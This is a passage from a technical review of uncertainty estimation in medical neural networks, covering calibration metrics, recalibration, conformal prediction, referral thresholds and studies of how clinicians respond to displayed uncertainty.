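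Entropy also helped with quality control because it was higher on poor scans. Two people had graded each of the 418 scans from 1 (good) to 4 (bad), and a third graded those on which they differed by more than one point. McClure and colleagues averaged the entropy over each scan, leaving out the background, to identify scans with a grade above 2. All three networks, including the ordinary one, did this significantly better than MRIQC, an existing quality-control program, and spike-and-slab dropout did best. McClure and colleagues did not report calibration error, and their quality-control test measured only how well entropy ranked poor scans above better ones.

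### Calibration on pulse signals

Many smartwatches record a pulse signal by shining light into the skin and measuring how much returns, which varies with blood volume. This technique is called photoplethysmography. In *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks*, Bench, Desai and colleagues (2025) used such signals to estimate blood pressure and to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke.

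For atrial fibrillation, they trained a small convolutional network on 106,249 signals from 88 people and tested it on 15,377 signals from 24 others. Each signal lasted 25 seconds. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with IVON, the optimiser that learns a mean-field Gaussian from curvature estimates. The network predicted a mean and a variance for each class's score. For each of 100 draws of the weights, they added random noise with that variance to the scores, applied the softmax and averaged the probabilities.

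Calibration was measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which bins signals by confidence, and by uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which bins predictions by total entropy and compares each bin's error rate with half its average entropy in bits. IVON's "starting curvature" sets the initial width of the weight distribution, and higher values make it narrower.

| Method and setting | AUROC | ECE, all signals | ECE, fibrillation | ECE, no fibrillation | UCE, all signals |
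|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 5% | 0.84 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.053 |
| Dropout, 10% | 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Dropout, 40% | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| IVON, starting curvature 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.106 |
| IVON, starting curvature 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| IVON, starting curvature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.074 | 0.122 | 0.119 | 0.044 |

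The six models' ranking by ECE is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by UCE. Bench and colleagues conclude that the best setting depends on how one expresses uncertainty, but a flaw in UCE probably explains much of the conflict. UCE compares the error rate with half the entropy, which is 0.23 for a model that is 90% confident. If that model is perfectly calibrated, it is wrong 10% of the time and its UCE is 0.13. If it is overconfident and wrong 20% of the time, its ECE is 0.10 but its UCE is only 0.03. With two classes, UCE can therefore favor overconfident models, so ECE is the better guide here. By ECE, wider weight distributions (a higher dropout rate or a lower starting curvature) gave better probabilities.

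The high ECE for fibrillation does not prove miscalibration. Bench and colleagues appear to have grouped the signals by true diagnosis, and even a calibrated model can look poorly calibrated in such a test. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 signals a 0.80 probability of fibrillation and another 300 a probability of 0.20. Of the 140 signals that really show fibrillation, it classifies 80 correctly, so its accuracy on them is 57% despite 80% confidence. The study's practical warning still holds, because the most certain predictions were mostly of no fibrillation, and a clinic that acted only on them would miss many cases.

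For blood pressure, the researchers used dropout with a larger network and 418,986 training signals from 1,293 surgical patients. They did not use IVON because training took too long. They included the same patients in the test set to imitate a device adjusted to its user. With a dropout rate of 5%, the average error was 8.6 mmHg for systolic pressure and 5.4 mmHg for diastolic. At 40%, the errors rose to 11.2 and 7.5 mmHg.

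Because the true pressures are known, the researchers could check the size of the predicted variances as well as their order. They tested coverage but note that, if errors are roughly normal, a model can pass by giving every prediction the same variance. They therefore also sorted predictions into N groups by predicted variance and calculated

ENCE = (1/N) Σ_j |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j

Here RMV_j is the square root of the average predicted variance in group j, and RMSE_j is the square root of the average squared error in that group. This expected normalised calibration error is zero when the average predicted variance equals the average squared error in every group. The medical studies of VDP omit a similar check.

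Both tests showed some calibration for most dropout rates, and lower rates appeared to give better calibration within small ranges of uncertainty. But for atrial fibrillation, the highest rate gave the best ECE, so the best dropout rate may depend on the task. Bench and colleagues took plots of individual predictions as a sign that the models overstated uncertainty. However, when errors are normal and the standard deviation is exactly right, 68% of errors are smaller than one standard deviation, so such a plot would make even a perfectly calibrated model look too cautious.

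Higher dropout rates also increased the epistemic share of total uncertainty, though the data had not changed. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.81 in every blood pressure model. Bench and colleagues advise against relying on the split to decide whether to collect more data. They did not test the models under dataset shift, such as on signals from another device.

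### A loss that ties confidence to uncertainty

The ELBO does not directly require uncertainty to be higher for wrong predictions. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* adds a loss that does. If the most probable of K classes has probability c, the total entropy must lie between

U_min = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

U_max = −c log c − (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(K − 1))

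The entropy is lowest when one other class has all the remaining probability, and highest when the other classes share it equally. With three classes and c = 0.6, it ranges from 0.67 to 0.95 in natural-log units. The new loss uses a confidence threshold, 0.9 in the chest X-ray experiment, and penalises a different distance in each of four cases.

| Prediction | Confidence | Distance penalised |
|---|---|---|
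| Correct | Above the threshold | Entropy from U_min |
| Correct | At or below the threshold | Confidence from the threshold |
| Wrong | Above the threshold | Confidence from the threshold |
| Wrong | At or below the threshold | Entropy from U_max |

Each record adds a penalty of −log(1 − d), where d is the distance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training maximises the ELBO alone for the first 5 to 30 passes through the data, then minimises a weighted sum of the negative ELBO and the penalty.

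The penalty does not depend on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. A network that always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes has a penalty of zero, whether it is right 95% of the time or 40%. Only the fit term of the ELBO moves its confidence toward its observed accuracy.

The researchers tested mean-field networks on chest X-rays (pneumonia, COVID-19 or neither), retinal photographs (five grades of retinopathy) and skin lesion images (seven kinds of lesion). They measured error ranking by accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, given a cut-off for "certain".

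| Images | Test images | Accuracy, without and with the loss | AvU, without and with the loss | ECE with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 8,483 | 95%, 97% | 0.43, 0.90 | 0.56% |
| Retinal photographs | 367 | 80%, 81% | 0.68, 0.76 | 8.62% |
| Skin lesions | 754 | 81%, 85% | 0.79, 0.84 | 9.25% |

AvU rose in all three domains, most of all on X-rays. But if every prediction were called certain, AvU would equal accuracy, which is 0.97, 0.81 and 0.85 for the networks with the new loss. Their actual AvU was lower than this on all three datasets. AvU can therefore rise because more correct predictions fall below the uncertainty cut-off, even if the uncertainty score is no better at separating errors from correct predictions.

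The study does not report the ECE of the networks trained without the new loss, so the loss's effect on how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies is unknown. With the loss, the ECE was excellent on X-rays but poor on the two smaller datasets. The X-ray result may also be too optimistic, because the pneumonia images came from two collections, the COVID-19 images from a third and the healthy images from a fourth. The network could therefore have learned to recognise the source as well as the disease.

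The study's own measure, boundary curve calibration error, compares entropy with the target curve without using outcomes, so a network that is always wrong could get a perfect score of zero. On X-rays, an adjustment after training cut this error from 1.44% to 0.79% but raised the ECE from 0.56% to 1.00%.

### Uncertainty when accuracy falls

The X-ray network was also tested on 8,500 images of conditions absent from its training data, such as emphysema and collapsed lungs. The entropy of its predictions separated these from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.71, or 0.75 after the adjustment. Uncertainty tended to be higher for unfamiliar diseases, but the two groups overlapped considerably. Before the adjustment, the probability of the top class worked as well as entropy. Six methods based on the network's internal features, including distance from the training data, did worse, with AUROCs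 from 0.59 to 0.65. Tests that replace measurements with random numbers, or apply an adult model to newborns, are probably too easy to predict how well a method will detect unfamiliar diseases in such images.

Training on a quarter of the retinal photographs, with the same test images, tested more directly whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. The averages below combine the published entropies for correct and wrong predictions.

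| Network and training data | Error rate | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new loss, all data | 20% | 0.44 |
| Without the new loss, a quarter | 30% | 0.75 |
| With the new loss, all data | 19% | 0.28 |
| With the new loss, a quarter | 24% | 0.39 |

Both networks became less certain as they made more errors, unlike Ahmed and colleagues' VDP network, whose median variance fell under a stronger attack. But the new loss lowered entropy in every case. The network trained with the new loss on a quarter of the data had lower average entropy than the plain network trained on all of it, even though it made more mistakes. The study interprets the lower and steadier entropy as a sign that the loss reduced the effect of epistemic uncertainty. Part of that reduction may be real, since accuracy improved, but a loss that rewards confidence in correct training predictions can also lower entropy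 without giving the network more information about new patients.

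## Recalibrating the model and referring uncertain cases

A hospital can change how confident a network's predictions are without retraining the network. It does this by applying a formula to the network's outputs, which it fits using a calibration set, a group of patients whose outcomes are known and whose data were not used in training.

### Adjusting the probabilities

Temperature scaling raises each class probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two outcomes, this divides the log-odds of the average risk p̄ by τ:

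log-odds of new risk = (log-odds of p̄) / τ

The user picks the τ that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. A τ of 2 turns a risk of 0.90 into 0.75 and a risk of 0.10 into 0.25.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend averaging the networks' predictions before fitting the temperature τ, because averaging lowers confidence. They measure overconfidence by the average of (y − p)² − p(1 − p), which is zero for a calibrated model and positive for an overconfident one. Averaging the predictions lowers this number by twice the variance between them, which improves calibration only if the individual networks are overconfident and otherwise worsens it. When they trained networks on blended pairs of images, which tends to make networks underconfident, averaging raised the calibration error of Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 from 0.049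 to 0.091. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found almost no difference between applying τ before and after averaging. Choosing τ to suit the averaged prediction probably matters more than when it is applied.

Temperature scaling leaves a risk of 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot repair a network that overestimates everyone's risk, such as one trained after discarding survivors. That takes an added constant:

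log-odds of new risk = a + b × (log-odds of p̄)

The earlier correction for discarded survivors has this form, with b equal to 1.

Isotonic regression chooses the new risks g(p) that minimise the sum of (y − g(p))² among all curves that never fall as p rises. Suppose four groups of 100 patients have predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and 4, 9, 7 and 30 of them die. The death rates of the two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges these groups, and the new risks are 4%, 8%, 8% and 30%. Merging assigns the same risk to patients whom the network had given different risks, and when there are few deaths, the steps in the curve partly reflect chance. If nobody in the lowest group had died, its new risk would be exactly zero, and a single later death there would make the log loss infinite.

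All these methods give the same recalibrated risk to any two patients who had the same original risk. They cannot correct the predictions for the dialysis patients in the earlier example, half of whom died when their predicted risk was 20%, unless the hospital fits a separate curve for dialysis patients and has recorded enough deaths among them to do so.

### Rescaling the variances

For a continuous outcome, one number can correct the size of all the predicted standard deviations. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, multiply each σ by

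s = √[(1/m) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² / σ_i²]

where m is the number of calibration cases. With errors of 3, 1 and 4 days and predicted standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, the ratios are 9, 1 and 4, so s is 2.16 and every interval becomes 2.16 times as wide.

They used Monte Carlo dropout on four imaging tasks, including estimating bone age and tracking surgical instruments, and found that it systematically understated the variance. They attribute this to overfitting, since a network learns its variances from its errors on training images, which are smaller than its errors on new ones. Scaling by s reliably fixed this, whereas a small neural network trained to make the correction tended to overfit the calibration set. They also point out that a flexible enough correction can make uncertainty look calibrated even when it is unrelated to the errors.

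Multiplying by s does not change the order of the cases by variance, so it neither improves nor harms error ranking. It would only bring the impossible variances of some VDP networks down to the scale of the squared errors. Even with the right s, a 95% interval of ±1.96σ has the right coverage only if the errors are roughly normal.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gets its intervals from the calibration errors themselves and needs no assumption about their shape. For a target coverage of 1 − α:

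1. Compute the absolute error |y − ŷ| for each of n calibration patients.
2. Let q be the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, report the interval ŷ ± q.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If a new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the patient's outcome. This holds even if the network predicts poorly, though its intervals will then be wide.

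The 95% coverage is an average over patients and over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With only 19 calibration patients, q is the largest of their errors. Average coverage is still 95%, but the hospital has a 13.5% chance of getting intervals that cover fewer than 90% of its future patients. With 99 calibration patients, the chance falls to 2.5%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that advertising a guarantee that holds for any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use calibration sets that are too small.

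For a yes/no outcome, the method reports a set containing death, survival or both. If 8% of patients die, sets that contain the true outcome for 95% of patients could leave out death for five of every eight who die. Computing q from the deaths alone gives a guarantee for patients who die, provided the calibration set has enough of them. With more classes, the sets can become too large. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for cervical cell images with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

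The plain interval has the same width for every patient. Dividing each calibration error by the Bayesian network's standard deviation σ for that patient before ranking, and reporting ŷ ± qσ, makes the interval wider for patients whose predictions are more uncertain. The network's standard deviations are useful here even if only their relative sizes are right.

### Length of stay in hospital

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) tested this combination on 61,538 admissions to 3,793 American hospitals. The base model is not a neural network but a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A Bayesian regression on top of it, with effects for hospitals and regions, supplies σ. All intervals in the table were meant to cover 95% of patients.

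| Intervals | Coverage | Average width | Coverage in the most uncertain fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 14.1% | 0.75 days | 12.7% to 15.5% |
| Plain conformal | 95.0% | 16.32 days | 81.7% |
| Hybrid, ŷ ± qσ | 94.3% | 15.99 days | 90.9% |

The paper concludes that well-calibrated Bayesian uncertainty cannot replace conformal calibration, but its Bayesian intervals appear to leave out the variation among patients. The text describes σ as including this variation, yet the average σ was 0.19 days. That gives an interval 0.74 days wide (2 × 1.96 × 0.19), almost the same as the reported width of 0.75 days, while the typical prediction error was about 6 days. An interval this narrow describes uncertainty about the average stay of similar patients, so we should not expect it to contain 95% of individual stays.

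With a standard deviation of 6 days, the Bayesian interval would have been about ±12 days. The plain conformal interval reached 95% coverage with ±8 days, so the Bayesian one would probably have covered too many patients. Isotonic regression raised the average σ to 2.71 days, but the Bayesian intervals were 0.75 days wide, so they did not use the corrected values. The Bayesian coverage figures are also inconsistent. Coverage was between 38% and 41% in each of the four regions, which together contain all the patients, so it cannot have been 14.1% overall in the same run.

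The 14.1% figure therefore shows what happens when outcome noise is missing, and is weak evidence about Bayesian intervals in general. The hybrid succeeded, but the conformal step had to multiply σ by about 42 instead of 1.96. It improved on plain conformal intervals by distributing the width differently among patients. Intervals were 21% narrower for the fifth of patients with the most certain predictions, and coverage rose by nine points for the fifth with the least certain, though it was still below target. The median stay was 3 days, so an interval of ±8 days is of limited use for planning beds.

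Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled calibration has no finite-sample guarantee, because patients in the same hospital resemble one another, which breaks the assumption such a guarantee requires. They also seem to have split the data by patient, so most test patients probably came from hospitals already in the training data. Coverage at a new hospital could be worse.

### Choosing whom to refer

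A referral threshold balances the model's mistakes against clinicians' work. The risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate against the share of patients for whom the model makes a prediction. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* reports four points on such a curve, from predicting for every patient to predicting only for those with the most certain results, and accuracy rose at each step. Referring more of the clean MedMNIST images also left fewer errors among the rest. MedCertAIn did better than its baselines on average along such a curve, and Lechuga López and colleagues, who developed it, suggest using the curve to choose an operating point. The curve alone does not determine that point, because the choice also depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral.

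Suppose a model classifies 1,000 patients as likely to survive, but 20 of them will die. The 150 patients with the most uncertain predictions include 16 of these deaths, the next 250 include 3, and the remaining 600 include 1. A review takes a doctor 15 minutes and counts as a loss of 1 unit. A missed death counts as a loss of 100 units, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | Refer nobody | Refer 150 | Refer 400 | Refer everyone |
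|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deaths among patients answered | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Error rate among patients answered | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | – |
| Hours of review | 0 | 37.5 | 100 | 250 |
| Cost per patient if reviewers catch every death | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cost per patient if they catch 80% | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.40 |

Moving from 150 referrals to 400 takes 250 more reviews and finds 3 more deaths, or 83 reviews per death. That is worth it at a price of 100 reviews per death, but only just. If reviewers catch 80% of the deaths, the price rises to 104 reviews each and the stricter threshold is no longer worthwhile. In general, referring a patient pays off when

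(chance of a missed death) × (chance that the review catches it) × (cost of a missed death) > cost of a review

If a missed death counted as a loss of 1,000 units and reviewers caught every death, even the 600 patients with the most certain predictions would be worth reviewing. Doctors' time would then limit how many patients the hospital could review, and it would have to choose which to review first.

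Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients are on dialysis, and that the network's predictions are uncertain for nearly all of them because its training data included few dialysis patients.

| | On dialysis (100) | Not on dialysis (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred at the 150 threshold | 90 | 60 |
| Deaths found | 6 | 10 |
| Deaths missed | 0 | 4 |
| Referred at the 400 threshold | 100 | 300 |
| Deaths found | 6 | 13 |
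| Deaths missed | 0 | 1 |

At the 150 threshold, 90% of dialysis patients are referred to a doctor, compared with 7% of other patients, so the model handles few of the dialysis unit's cases on its own. Reviewing dialysis patients takes up 60% of the doctors' time, but doctors find only one death per 15 of these reviews, compared with one per 6 for other patients. All four missed deaths are among patients not on dialysis. Epistemic uncertainty can be high because a group is rare, so ranking patients by it does not necessarily put those with the greatest expected harm first.

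A wide interval also matters only if it could change the doctor's decision. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. A patient with an interval from 30% to 95% would get the drug anyway. A patient with an interval from 5% to 30% might not, so that case is more worth reviewing even though the interval is much narrower.

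### What clinicians do when they see the uncertainty

This assumes that doctors decide better when they see a high uncertainty score, and few studies have tested that. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Only two tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the system was highly certain.

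The most relevant experiment used a Bayesian neural network to check pills rather than predict risk. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check whether photographs of pills matched the prescription. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice. A randomly chosen half of the pharmacists saw only the advice, while the other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers selected images so that the AI was right only 79% of the time.

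| Situation | Checks per person with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, advice only | Correct, with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly rejects a wrong pill | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approves a wrong pill | 2 | not given | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI rightly approves the correct pill | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects the correct pill | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
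| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram helped protect pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong pill. That conclusion rests on two checks by each of the 15 people in a group. The histogram group made 25 correct decisions out of 30, and the group that saw only the advice made 23. Across all checks, the histogram group was slightly less accurate. The histogram seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general, so they rejected more wrong pills but also more correct ones. The histogram group was also faster, but its members were on average seven years younger.

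Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images with advice from a model that was 81% accurate. When the model's top probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. The results give only weak support to the abstract's claim that high confidence raised trust and led to overreliance. The rise in trust was not significant (p = 0.169). Accuracy reportedly fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). These p-values look swapped, because exchanging them gives the two estimates nearly equal standard errors, as with the other three outcomes. If so, the significant drop was on low-confidence images, which are probably just harder to diagnose.

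Two smaller studies had mixed results. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, showing nine physicians the uncertainty in AI-drawn outlines raised their trust ratings from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the outlines are right. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw uncertainty scores beside predictions about blood cells and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the experts may have been relying on the scores.

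This evidence is limited, and none of it shows that displaying a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty improves care. The mortality app of Epifano and colleagues cannot show whether it does, because clinicians recorded their predictions before they saw the network's.

### Checks before and after deployment

A hospital should start with data from its own patients, since Barreñada and colleagues found that differences between patient populations create uncertainty that larger datasets cannot remove. It can fit any recalibration on one group of recent patients and test it on a later group, using calibration plots, coverage and missed deaths, each broken down by relevant patient groups. The hospital should also compare the uncertainty score with p(1 − p) at the same number of referrals. If referring patients by the uncertainty score catches no more errors, the hospital can use p(1 − p), which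 is simpler.

Running the model for a few weeks without showing anyone its output would show how many referrals it makes per day and from which wards. Clinicians should then assess similar cases with and without seeing its output. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* recommends reporting how often outputs are uncertain and recording errors the AI introduces. It also notes that a system can agree better with the reference diagnosis while causing unnecessary examinations.

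After deployment, the hospital can compare observed with expected deaths and track the share of patients referred and the distribution of each input. Small changes take time to detect because, with 80 deaths expected among 1,000 patients, chance alone can easily produce anywhere from 63 to 97. A stable referral rate does not prove that the model is safe, because under one attack on MedMNIST images the variance fell as accuracy collapsed.

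Referral also distorts the data used for monitoring. If specialists see only the referred photographs of the retina, the hospital never learns about mistakes among those the model graded itself, so it has to send a random sample of these to a specialist as well. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 would contain one mistake on average, so this check needs thousands of images. When a model predicts death, the outcome is always known, but a warning that leads to successful treatment will look like a false alarm. Recalibrating on such records would make the model underestimate the risk for patients like those whom the warning saved.
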